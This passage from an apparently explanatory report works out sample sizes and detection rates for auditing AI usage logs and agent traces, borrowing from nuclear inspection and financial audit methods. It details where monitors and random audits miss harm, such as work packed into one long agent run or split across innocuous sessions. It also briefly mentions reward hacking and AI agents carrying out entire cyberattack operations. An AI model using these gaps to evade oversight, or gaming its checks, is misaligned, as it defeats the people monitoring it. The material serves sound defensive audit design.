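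These calculations work however the harmful runs are arranged in the list, as long as the auditor draws each record individually at random. It is often easier to draw customers and read several sessions from each, but sessions from the same customer tend to be alike, so each additional one adds less information. Kaur discusses the same problem in test requests written from shared templates, and gives the standard correction, which is to divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If an auditor reads 25 sessions from each of 100 customers and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 2,500 sessions provide only as much information as about 735 drawn individually. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, since the correction was designed for estimating averages rather than the chance of finding nothing.

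### Common failures need few audits

The same formula gives much smaller sample sizes when failures are common. If a quarter of projects would fail the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, 17 random audits would all pass with probability 0.75^17, or about 0.75%. Sixteen audits would give just under a 99% chance of detecting at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% | Audits for 99% | Sound projects among the 99% sample, on average |
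|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 86 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 40 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 13 |

If one record in a million were harmful, a 99% chance of detection would take 4.6 million records instead of 17. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, which depends partly on the unit being audited. Bodkin and colleagues audit whole contributions, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. One contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, and it can fail even if most of those runs are fine. They also worry mainly about a systematic loss of understanding across a company, which would be common if it happened at all. If only one contribution in a thousand failed, they would need about 4,600 audits, each requiring preparation and a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes.

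The calculation assumes that the audited projects are independent and that the number of projects is unlimited. If auditors take several projects from the same team, the first assumption overstates the chance of detection, since a team that has stopped checking its AI's work may fail on all of them. The second assumption slightly overstates the number of audits needed. In a company with 60 projects a quarter, 15 of which would fail an audit, 14 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

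### Comparing two rates takes more data than finding one case

To find out whether a new safeguard has reduced misuse, a provider has to compare the rates before and after, which takes much more reading than finding a single case. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of recognising a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, if they accept a 5% risk of reporting a fall that didn't happen. They need 4,670 in each group if the test also has to be able to recognise a rise. By comparison, 299 prompts give a 95% chance of finding at least one case at a rate of 1%.

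This is because both counts vary by chance. In usage records, 3,679 sessions from before the safeguard would contain about 37 harmful ones on average, and 3,679 from afterwards would contain about 18. Counts like these typically vary by about their square root, so the difference of 18 has an error of about 7. A difference of that size is just large enough to distinguish from chance most of the time. With 299 sessions from each period, the auditor would expect three harmful sessions before and one or two after. About a third of the time, the later sample would contain at least as many as the earlier one, even though the rate had halved.

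For any low starting rate p, detecting that the rate has halved takes about 37/p records in each group, compared with 3/p to find one case. At a starting rate of 1%, the auditor reads 7,358 sessions in total, about 7,300 of them harmless. At one in a million, the auditor would need 37 million sessions from before the safeguard and another 37 million from after it, nearly all harmless.

Kaur finds the same gap in the test sets that AI companies use. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would almost certainly give at least one when tested on AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests. If a newer model halved that rate, the same test would have only a 23% chance of detecting the change. With the largest set in Kaur's review, which has 2,100 items, the chance would be 59%.

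## Planning for actors who pack their activity into few sessions

The sample sizes so far are based on a fixed number of harmful records, D, that the auditor doesn't know. But an actor can make D smaller by doing the same harmful work in fewer records, which makes the audit more likely to miss it. Nuclear inspectors have planned for this kind of opponent for decades by working out the smallest D that would matter and making the sample large enough to detect it.

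### The fewest items that would matter

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state declares what it holds, item by item, and inspectors measure a random sample of items to see whether the declared material is there. They start planning from the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing.

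Inspectors sort the items into strata, which are groups of similar items such as cans of the same powder. For each stratum they calculate d, the smallest number of items that someone would have to falsify to obtain the goal amount, usually one significant quantity. This is the goal divided by the average content of an item, rounded up. The agency's older statistical manual, IAEA (1982), explains that a diverter does best to falsify as few items as possible and to take as much as possible from each. Inspectors then choose β, the chance of missing the diversion that they are willing to accept, and calculate the sample size:

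n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

This is the earlier approximation for a finite population, with d in place of D. The inspectors plan for d, without needing to believe that anyone has falsified that many items, because it is the hardest case to detect that still matters. A diverter who emptied more items than necessary would be easier to catch.

Suppose a store has 200 items and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of 8 kg. If each item holds 1 kg, a diverter has to empty eight of them, and the inspectors need to check about 50. If each holds 4 kg, the diverter has to empty only two, and the inspectors need to check about 137. If each holds 8 kg, the diverter has to empty only one, and the inspectors need to check 180.

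The rule can give a slightly larger sample than necessary. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, show that the exact sample size is at most three items smaller in all cases relevant to safeguards. For the store of 1 kg items, the rule gives 50.02, which rounds up to 51, and the exact answer is 50. For the 4 kg items, both methods give 137. The 1982 manual also gives the refinement that Aslam and colleagues recommend for election audits.

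Assuming that all items in a stratum hold the same amount can cause a more serious error. In *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) treat each item's content as random, so the number of items a diverter needs is also random. Suppose 20 of the 200 items hold 2 kg each and the other 180 hold about 0.89 kg each, so the average is still 1 kg. A diverter who takes the largest items now needs four instead of eight, and a sample of 50 has only a 69% chance of including one of them.

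The inspectors can fix this by putting the 20 large items in a stratum of their own. Under the rule, they then check 9 of the 20 large items and 41 of the 180 small ones. The total is still 50 checks, but the chance of detection returns to 90%, whichever mixture of large and small items the diverter takes. Large items, which hold about twice as much material, are now about twice as likely to be checked (45% versus 23%).

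A diverter could also take part of the goal from each of several strata. If the inspectors have sized each stratum's sample to detect the whole goal, they will miss a theft of half the goal with probability β^(1/2), and a theft of a tenth of it with probability β^(1/10). The chance of missing every theft is the product of these probabilities. Multiplying them adds the exponents, which sum to one because the thefts add up to the whole goal, so the product is β. The IAEA's 1982 manual works through an example for a uranium plant with seven strata, a goal of 1,500 kg and a β of 5%. If someone takes 400 kg from one stratum, 1,000 kg from another and 100 kg from a third, the inspectors have a 45% chance of missing the first theft, a 14% chance of missing the second and an 81% chance of missing the third, but only a 4.9% chance of missing all three.

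The manual compares these sample sizes with a solution from game theory, in which the diverter chooses the plan most likely to escape detection and the inspectors choose the samples that minimize that chance. The two methods agree closely. For the two strata with the most uranium, the rule gives 470 and 475 checks, and game theory gives 479 and 477. The game-theory answer for 95% detection is about one check per 500 kg of uranium, a third of the goal, however many containers hold it.

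### Large defects in few items, small ones in many

Taking a little material from many items leaves more falsified items for inspectors to draw in a sample, but makes each one harder to recognise. The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of defect. In a gross defect, all or most of an item's declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some of it remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

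*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) works through the trade-off for a pool holding 2,500 used reactor fuel assemblies. Each assembly is a bundle of 96 fuel pins containing 2 kg of plutonium in total, so someone could divert 8 kg by removing every pin from four assemblies or one pin from each of 384. The inspectors have three instruments. A viewer that shows the glow of the fuel takes an experienced inspector about three seconds per assembly, but detects a diversion only when all the pins are gone. A digital camera takes a minute and detects one when at least 30% are gone. A gamma-ray scanner can detect a single missing pin, but takes seven minutes, including the time to move the assembly into position.

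For each instrument, the hardest case is the largest theft per assembly that the next quicker instrument would miss, because it leaves the fewest falsified assemblies to find. The inspectors have to meet three such cases to reach 90% detection:

| Pins missing from each falsified assembly | Assemblies falsified to obtain 8 kg | Instruments that would notice | Assemblies to check with any of those instruments |
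|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 96 | 14 | Scanner | 379 |
| 95 of 96 | 5 | Scanner or camera | 922 |
| All 96 | 4 | Scanner, camera or viewer | 1,094 |

A scan counts towards all three requirements, because the scanner detects everything the other instruments do. The inspectors can therefore scan 379 assemblies, photograph another 543 and look at a further 172 through the viewer. This takes about 53 hours, compared with about 128 hours for scanning all 1,094. Krieger and colleagues consider even 53 hours unrealistic. Lowering the target to 50% detection reduces the time to about 17 hours.

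A quick check of everything can't replace the slow instrument. In another example from Krieger and colleagues, inspectors with 2,000 assemblies can scan only 20 and use the viewer on the other 1,980. They check every assembly, but have only about a 3% chance of detecting a diverter who leaves a few pins in each. With the scanner and the camera, they could reach a 90% chance by scanning 560 assemblies and photographing 808. With only the scanner and the viewer, they would need 1,072 scans to do the same.

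Inspectors also have to look for bias defects, which may be smaller than the error in any single measurement. Suppose each measurement has a random error of 1% and someone has removed 0.5% from every item. No single item looks wrong, but the average over 100 items has a random error of only 0.1%, and the shortage is five times that. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* examines plans in which inspectors judge each item separately and also add up the differences across a stratum, which detects bias defects better. However, if an instrument always reads slightly high or low, more measurements will not average the error away.

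The agency has software for choosing the mixture. In *SAMPLAN*, Bevill, Binner and Norman describe a plan as combining cheap on-site measurements with precise laboratory analyses to reach the required detection probability at the lowest cost. That cost includes inspectors' time, shipping and disruption to the facility.

These plans usually assume that a diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item. Krieger and colleagues tested a plan designed for 50% detection against an uneven theft, and it detected the theft about 91% of the time when the inspectors chose the assemblies to scan first. They leave open whether taking equal amounts is always the worst case. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* tests the same assumption and finds that the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements is considerably more complex than the standard model suggests.

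An auditor of AI use faces much the same trade-off. A dangerous project done in a few sessions is easy to miss in a random sample, but each session contains a large part of the project. If the work is spread over hundreds of sessions, even a small sample will include some of them, but each may look like ordinary coursework or programming. Many quick checks can find the blatant sessions, while a smaller number of slow, careful readings can find those with fainter signs. The auditor can also add up weak signs across one customer's sessions, much as an inspector adds up small shortages across a stratum.

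### From plutonium to sessions

In an AI audit, d is the fewest sessions in which someone could complete a dangerous project. If d is 40, an auditor needs to sample about 7% of all sessions to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those 40. If the same project can be completed in four sessions, the auditor needs to sample about 53%. In a population of a million sessions, this increases the sample from about 72,000 to 527,000.

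The IAEA doesn't always aim for 90% or 95%. It commonly uses three levels, with target detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. An AI auditor who can't afford to read half of all sessions can use the same approach and choose a lower target openly:

| Fewest sessions needed (d) | Share to sample for 20% detection | For 50% | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
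| 10 | 2.2% | 6.7% | 21% | 26% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 16% | 44% | 53% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 90% | 95% |

The last row is realistic for AI agents. In three of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, a single copy of Claude carried out the whole operation in one run of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so one record contained all of it. For an operation like that, d is 1 and the detection probability equals the sampling fraction. An auditor who bases d on ordinary chat sessions, which may last a few minutes, will badly overestimate the chance of catching an agent that can do days of work in one run.

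The auditor can partly correct for this by cutting long runs into pieces of equal length and sampling the pieces. A 34-hour run becomes 34 one-hour records. If all 34 contained harmful activity, the auditor would need to sample 8.4% of the pieces for a 95% chance of detection, compared with 95% of the runs if they were left whole. If only three of the hours were harmful, d would be 3 and the required share of pieces would be 63%. A reviewer who sees only one hour may also lack the context to recognise harmful activity, so the auditor should keep the rest of the run available for checking anything that looks odd.

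A provider with several products can treat each as a stratum, as the inspectors do with different kinds of container. If the auditor samples chat, the API and a coding agent each heavily enough to detect a project carried out entirely in that product, a project divided among all three is about as likely to be caught, provided that every harmful session counts towards the same total. Rounding can make a divided project less likely to be caught. Krieger and colleagues describe a pool with two kinds of fuel assembly, holding 1.5 kg and 3 kg of plutonium, in which separate plans for 90% detection give only 88% against a diverter who takes 2 kg from the first kind and 6 kg from the second. The planners had rounded the number of larger assemblies needed for 8 kg up to three, but 6 kg takes exactly two. When d is small for each product, the auditor should check the chance of detection for a few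 such divisions and sample more records if necessary.

### Drawing in proportion to size

Financial auditors give larger records a higher chance of selection because large amounts can be hidden in a few records. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office publishes with federal inspectors general, describes the usual method, called monetary-unit sampling. The auditor selects dollars, each with an equal chance, and examines the invoice that contains each selected dollar. A $10,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be examined as a $1,000 one.

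An AI auditor can draw tool calls or tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in the same way. If the harmful share of all tool calls is h and the auditor makes n independent draws, the chance of hitting at least one harmful call is 1 − (1 − h)^n. The formula doesn't include the number of sessions, so the way harmful calls are packed into sessions doesn't affect the chance of hitting one.

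Suppose a provider has a million sessions containing 100 million tool calls, and a dangerous project takes 4,000 calls. The harmful share is one in 25,000, and by the rule of three the auditor needs 75,000 draws for a 95% chance of detection. In practice the auditor would probably put the sessions in random order, choose a random starting point and then take every 1,333rd call, so as to avoid drawing the same call twice. Compare this with drawing 75,000 sessions at random, or 7.5% of them, assuming that the reviewer reads every selected session in full and recognises the harm:

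| How the 4,000 calls are packed | Detection if every session has an equal chance | Detection if every tool call has an equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 sessions of 100 calls | 96% | 96% |
| 4 sessions of 1,000 calls | 27% | 99.6% |
| 1 session of 4,000 calls | 7.5% | 100% |

Packing the work into fewer sessions now makes detection slightly more likely. A session of 4,000 calls is longer than the interval between selected calls, so the auditor can't miss it. Harmless work in the same session makes the session longer and so more likely to be drawn.

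The disadvantage is that long sessions take longer to read. Suppose 90% of the million sessions have 10 calls each and the other 10% have 910, which gives the same average of 100. Nearly all the selected calls fall in long sessions, so an auditor who reads each selected session in full must read about 62 million calls, compared with 7.5 million when every session has an equal chance of selection. Software might be able to read 62 million calls, but people could not. Reading only the stretch around each selected call would take far less time, but then the harm has to be recognisable from that stretch, and the auditor is no longer certain to detect it in the longest sessions.

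AI records easily meet some of GAO's conditions for monetary-unit sampling. The auditor has to know the size of every item, and providers generally have this information because they bill by the token. GAO's auditors use the method when they expect no more than 10% of the sampled units to contain errors, and dangerous use is much rarer than that. When the sizes are unknown, GAO suggests drawing items at random and making the preliminary sample at least 25% larger than monetary-unit sampling would require. That margin can be too small when an actor packs activity into few sessions. For a project in four sessions, the random sample in the example would have to be about seven times as large to reach 95%.

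The condition that an error cannot be larger than the item's selected amount does not hold for AI sessions. It holds when auditors look for overstated amounts. In GAO's example, a $1,000 item cannot be misstated by more than $1,000. But the danger in an AI session isn't proportional to its length, and a single short answer might contain the one step that somebody was missing. In the example, a harmful session of five calls has a 0.4% chance of being drawn when auditors sample by tool call, but a 7.5% chance when every session is equally likely to be selected.

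The auditor can guard against both by splitting the budget between 37,500 sessions drawn at random and 37,500 draws by tool call. The project in 40 ordinary sessions then still has a 95% chance of detection, the project in four long ones has an 87% chance, and the harmful session of five calls has about a 4% chance. The split gives up some protection against long operations to cover short ones better. It is probably the safer choice unless the auditor has good reason to think the harm takes a lot of work.

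### Drawing whole accounts

An auditor can get more context by sampling whole accounts instead of individual sessions and reading all the activity in each one. A question about growing bacteria means little by itself, but may look different next to the same person's questions from the previous three weeks.

Concentration also lowers the chance that a random draw of accounts includes any harmful sessions. Suppose the auditor samples 1% and there are 100 harmful sessions. If each harmful session belongs to a different account, drawing 1% of accounts has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If all 100 belong to one account, the chance is 1%. Drawing 1% of sessions has a 63% chance in both cases. Both methods find one harmful session on average, but when one account has all 100, drawing accounts finds either all of them or none.

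Account draws are therefore a poor way to find a single determined actor, unless the extra context makes an enormous difference to what the reviewer can recognise. They are better suited to finding harmful activity that many people carry out separately and that shows only over a series of sessions. A draw is most likely to select a harmful account in the case of the 100 accounts with one harmful session each, but the extra context helps least in that case.

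The auditor can get both the context and the higher chance of selection by sampling sessions and then opening the whole account behind each one. An account's chance of being opened then rises with its number of sessions. At 1% sampling, the chance is 1% for an account with one session and 63% for an account with 100.

This costs a good deal of privacy. Suppose a provider has a million accounts with 10 sessions each:

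| Design | People affected | Sessions opened |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 1% of accounts and read everything | 10,000, each with a full history | 100,000 |
| Draw 1% of sessions and read only those | About 96,000, nearly all with one session each | 100,000 |
| Draw 1% of sessions and open the whole account | About 96,000, each with a full history | About 960,000 |

One user's full history reveals more than the same number of sessions from different people, because details that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined. If one session mentions an illness, another an employer and a third a street, a reader of all three may be able to work out who has the illness.

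To link sessions reliably, the auditor also needs each one to carry an account identifier that stays the same over time, and the provider has to keep sessions long enough for a history to build up. Under a 30-day retention rule, the records of a three-month project are never all on file at once. One person may have several accounts, and connecting them would take payment details, phone numbers or device information, which the auditor would otherwise have no reason to see. API accounts often have the opposite problem, because one customer's key may carry requests from thousands of people. If the audit selected such an account, the auditor would have to read a whole company's traffic and might be unable to separate out any one person's history.

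A provider can reduce the exposure by replacing names with random codes before review, letting software read the histories first, and deleting the linked file afterwards. An auditor could also read single sessions and open the rest of an account only when one looks suspicious, much as the IAEA's follow-up plans have inspectors calculate an additional sample after they find a defect. In the example, this would expose a few full histories instead of 96,000. It would miss activity that looks innocent in every single session, so an auditor worried about that kind of harm may still want a small random sample of complete accounts.

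### What stands in for a significant quantity

All of these plans depend on knowing how much dangerous activity matters, and AI auditors have no agreed figure like the "significant quantity" that nuclear inspectors use for each material. The IAEA's figures are approximate, and the agency warns against confusing them with the critical mass needed for a chain reaction, but they are based on physics and manufacturing and are the same for every state. The number of sessions someone needs to make progress on a weapon depends on what that person already knows and how much the model can help.

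Plutonium also adds up in a way that AI answers don't. Eight kilograms is the same amount whether it comes from two containers or eight. But forty sessions of dangerous questions might only repeat what is in any textbook, while one answer might solve the problem that had stopped the project. The rule's d counts every record equally. This is roughly right for work that takes sustained effort, such as breaking into a network, but much less so for information that someone needs only once.

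The AI auditor has one advantage over the inspectors because an AI provider normally creates its own usage records. An outside user can't simply invent a session or leave one out, whereas a state under inspection draws up the list of items itself and may falsify it.

A provider could estimate d by giving testers a harmless task of similar difficulty and counting the sessions and tool calls they need. It should plan for the quickest testers rather than the average ones, and repeat the exercise for each new model, because a more capable agent can do more in one run. Different harms would need different figures, just as the significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 20 tonnes for thorium. The number of tool calls is probably more useful than the number of sessions, because it doesn't depend on how someone divides the work and the provider can use it directly to plan random draws of tool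 calls.

Even with such tests, d will be uncertain, and planning for its average is a mistake. Suppose an auditor thinks a project is equally likely to need four sessions or 40. The average is 22, so under the rule the auditor would sample 12.7% of sessions to reach 95% detection. A sample of that size has a 99.6% chance of catching a 40-session project but only a 42% chance of catching a four-session one, so the overall chance is about 71%. To have a 95% chance of catching the four-session project, the auditor has to sample 53% of sessions.

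## Allowing for reviewers who miss harm or raise false alarms

Most of the sample sizes so far assume that a reviewer recognises every harmful record the auditor draws and never flags a harmless one.

### Missed cases put a ceiling on detection

An auditor finds a given harmful record only by drawing it, which has probability f, and then recognising it, which has probability s, the reviewer's sensitivity. The chance of both is fs, so the formula for a finite population becomes:

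Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − fs)^D

To reach a chosen detection probability, the auditor takes the sampling fraction a perfect reviewer would need and divides it by s. If the result is more than 100%, no sample is large enough.

| Harmful sessions (D) | Share to read for 95% detection if s is 100% | If s is 80% | If s is 50% | If s is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Impossible (80% at most) | Impossible (50% at most) | Impossible (20% at most) |
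| 3 | 63% | 79% | Impossible (88% at most) | Impossible (49% at most) |
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 52% | Impossible (89% at most) |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 15% |

If there are 100 harmful sessions, an auditor can make up for a reviewer who misses half of the harmful sessions they read by having them read twice as many sessions. If there are only three, the same reviewer can't reach a 95% chance of detecting at least one, even by reading every session. If there is only one, reading every session detects it with probability s, the chance that the reviewer recognizes a harmful session, and the auditor can raise that probability only by improving the review.

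A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Two people who each recognise 80% of harmful sessions would both miss only 4% of them. Running the same model twice probably helps much less, because it is likely to miss the same sessions both times.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer's chance of catching each harmful record is independent of the others, which can be badly wrong when one actor produced them all. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of harm, and a reviewer always recognises four of them and never the fifth. The average sensitivity is 80%. If an actor has ten sessions, all involving the same kind of harm, and the reviewer reads every one, the formula puts the chance of missing all ten at about one in ten million, when it is actually one in five. The auditor therefore needs the sensitivity for the particular harm the audit is looking for,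 which may be far from the average over all policy violations. Tax authorities have a similar problem, since even a thorough audit misses some undeclared income.

### Ten thousand false alarms for each true case

At a base rate of one in a million, a million sessions contain, on average, one harmful session and 999,999 harmless ones. A reviewer with a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 10,000 of the harmless ones. Missing some harmful sessions raises the number of false alarms for each harmful session found, to about 12,800 at a sensitivity of 78%.

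| Base rate | False alarms per harmful session at a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

If one session in a million is harmful, the rule of three gives a sample of about 3 million sessions. Software could read them, but it would send human reviewers about 30,000 false alarms along with the three harmful sessions expected on average. At five minutes each, reviewing the flags would take one person well over a year. If the software flags 78% of harmful sessions and reviewers confirm 90% of those, the whole process has a sensitivity of only 70%. Reviewers who have closed several thousand harmless flags in a row may also start closing flags too quickly.

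False alarms also mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles the harm, such as microbiologists and security researchers, so reviewers may open the same people's sessions repeatedly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes how hard it can be for a provider to tell a nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb. A false alarm can reduce a user's privacy even if nobody reads the session, because a provider may keep flagged chats longer than others.

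An average false-positive rate hides this unevenness. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) studies AI monitors that look for reward hacking, in which a model games the check on its work instead of doing the task. It counts false alarms separately for agents that failed honestly and agents that succeeded honestly. An auditor looking for weapons work could similarly measure one false-positive rate on ordinary sessions and another on legitimate biology.

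Reviewers can usually lower the false-positive rate by demanding stronger evidence before they flag something, but then they miss more harm. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) finds this trade-off in most of the AI monitors it tests. False-positive rates far below 1% are possible. In the contractor chats that Anthropic checked for biological misuse, a 1% rate would have flagged about 1.3 million of the 133 million exchanges, but the model flagged only 1,197 transcripts. A low number of flags is reassuring only if the model also catches most of the real misuse.

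A high false-positive rate is easier to accept when another model reviews the flagged material. Anthropic makes this argument for two-stage classifiers, in which a first stage that uses little compute passes doubtful exchanges to a better one. In the wide search described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first filter sent 9.2 million transcripts to the next stage, or 2.3 million for each of the four incidents. Claude read them all because there were too many for any human team.

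It also takes a lot of testing to show that a false-positive rate is low. A classifier Anthropic tested for nuclear weapons questions detected 94.8% of harmful synthetic conversations with no false positives. By the rule of three, finding no false positives among 100 harmless conversations is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, Anthropic would have had to test 3 million harmless conversations without a false positive.

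### Grading one model against another

The 78% in the example above comes from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). In this method, Claude assesses each of its own conversations right after it responds. A short added instruction asks Claude to report whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it was, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look, with a one-sentence explanation. This needs little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and still holds it in its cache. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the method adds less than 2% to the computing cost of running the model, while some separate safety models add nearly a quarter.

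On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. 凤凰网 reports a comparison of four model sizes in which, at the same false-positive rate, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, the model still caught nearly as many of these violations. This is encouraging because auditors can't list every kind of harm beforehand.

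But 78% is a rate of agreement with another classifier, and the auditor needs to know the share of truly harmful conversations that the method catches. Suppose the stronger classifier recognises 80% of them. If self-assessment catches 78% of those and none of the ones the stronger classifier missed, its sensitivity is 62%. If it also catches all of the missed ones, its sensitivity is 82%. The comparison can't show which case is true, because it treats every harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed as harmless, and even counts a correct flag on one as a false positive.

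Self-assessment probably also shares some blind spots with stronger models, since Claude learned the method from examples written by one of them, Claude Mythos Preview. Harm that both models miss doesn't affect the 78% figure.

For very rare harms, the agreement rate may mostly measure whether the two models flag the same harmless conversations. If the stronger classifier has a false-positive rate of only 0.01% and one conversation in a million is harmful, about 99% of its flags are wrong. This matters less for common policy violations, where most flags may be right. For work towards a weapon, the auditor would need relevant experts to judge a sample of conversations, including some that neither model flagged.

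### A cheaper reviewer can find more

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured how much detection an auditor loses by reading only parts of each run. In their system, a set of rules called a gate selects actions that look risky, and an AI auditor examines each one along with what the agent did before it. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command, and others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something outside. A second model improves the rules and the auditor's instructions over several rounds, using examples of harmful runs the system missed and harmless runs it flagged.

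They tested the method on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public collection of simulated workplace tasks. The test set had 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe:

| Method | Unsafe runs found | Safe runs wrongly flagged | AI audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% (66 of 81) | 11.8% (8 of 68) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% (30 of 81) | 13.2% (9 of 68) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
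| Gate after tuning | 72.8% (59 of 81) | 5.9% (4 of 68) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than the full audit and found seven fewer unsafe runs. The full audit found ten unsafe runs that the gated audit missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the action that revealed the problem, for example because the log recorded which numbered button the agent clicked but not the text on it. In the other five, the AI auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

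An auditor with a fixed token budget may still detect more with the gate. The tokens needed to audit every action in 10% of runs are enough for a gated audit of about 33%. If ten runs are harmful, the full audit has a 57% chance of finding at least one, and the gated audit has a 93% chance. If only one run is harmful, the chances are 8% and 24%. In that case, auditing every action is better only when the auditor has enough tokens to do it for about 90% of all runs. The gated audit raises more false alarms in total because it covers over three times as many runs.

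The evidence that the tuning reduces false alarms is weak. The drop from eight false alarms to four among 68 safe runs could easily be due to chance, and in a separate validation set the tuning doubled the false alarm rate, from 12.1% to 24.2%. Even at a rate of 5.9% (four in 68), if one run in a million were harmful, an auditor would get about 81,000 false alarms for each harmful run found.

In 14 of the 59 unsafe runs that the tuned gate found, the AI auditor never gave a verdict of harm. Its provider's safety system refused the request, apparently because of harmful content in the run, and Zhang, Yang and Xu counted the refusal as a detection. Excluding these refusals, the method found at least 55.6% of unsafe runs. The researchers recommend treating refusals as flags, which seems right, since treating them as clean would mean missing some of the most blatant cases. But refusals can be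 mistaken. One depended on the word "silently" in a request to take screenshots every few seconds.

The test runs were probably also easier to judge than real ones. The researchers kept only runs on which a rule-based checker and an AI judge agreed, and they left out unsuccessful attempts. This made the labels more reliable but removed many doubtful cases, which an auditor of real use would have to judge.

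### Harm that no single record reveals

A reviewer can sometimes understand a harmful record fully and still see nothing wrong. One session that drafts affectionate messages, another that automates a chat program and a third that builds an investment page might each be legitimate, but together they look like a romance scam. If the reviewer reads the sessions separately, s is close to zero, and 1 − (1 − fs)^D stays close to zero even if the auditor draws many sessions.

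Random sampling also separates related sessions. If a reviewer needs to see three particular sessions to recognise the harm, a 10% sample has only a one in a thousand chance of including all of them. If any three out of ten are enough, the chance is 7%, whereas the chance of including at least one of the ten is 65%. The auditor therefore has to group related sessions before drawing the sample or look them up afterwards, as with whole accounts.

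Sessions that share an account are easy to group. Without such a link, checking every pair among a million sessions would take about 500 billion comparisons, so the auditor needs a way to narrow the search. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) address the wider problem in *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces*. A trace is the record of what an agent did.

An audit can use several records together by adding up weak signs. The auditing system of Zhang, Yang and Xu does this within a single run, flagging the run after one action that the AI auditor labels malicious or three that it labels suspicious. Counting suspicious actions added eight correct detections and one false alarm on the test set, but two correct detections and five false alarms on the validation set. The usefulness of counting weak signs therefore depends a lot on what the harmless runs look like.

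Anthropic adds up self-assessment flags across conversations. Every night, according to 凤凰网, its system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. In one investigation, Anthropic used the flags to find that a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. In September the flags led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate scams. Zhang, Xia and colleagues write that other methods had missed some of the large-scale misuse found through self-assessment.

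Grouping flags by account reduces false alarms because random errors rarely produce several flags in one small account. Suppose each account has 20 conversations a day, and staff review an account after three flags in a day. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate is 1%, a harmless account reaches three flags on about one day in a thousand. At a sensitivity of 78%, an account with ten harmful conversations reaches three flags almost every time. But an account with a single harmful conversation reaches three only about 1% of the time, so the auditor would still have to review some high-priority flags individually to catch an actor who does all the harmful work in one conversation.

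Errors also aren't independent. A microbiologist who triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more that week. High traffic also produces more false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a company with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would get about ten false flags a day. The threshold has to rise with the account's traffic, and ideally it should also reflect the customer's normal use.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

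An auditor can measure sensitivity by planting known harmful records among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer recognises. The reviewer shouldn't know which records are planted or how many there are. If software screens the records before people read them, the auditor has to plant the harmful records before the screening, because planting them among the flagged records would test only the people. The auditor must also keep a list of the planted records and exclude them from n and from any estimate of real harm.

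A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's sensitivity. If a reviewer recognises 16 of 20 planted cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. In the two simulated systems that Zhang, Yang and Xu built, their method caught all ten attacks in each and flagged none of the ten harmless runs. Catching ten out of ten is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 74%, and flagging none of ten with a false-positive rate as high as 26%.

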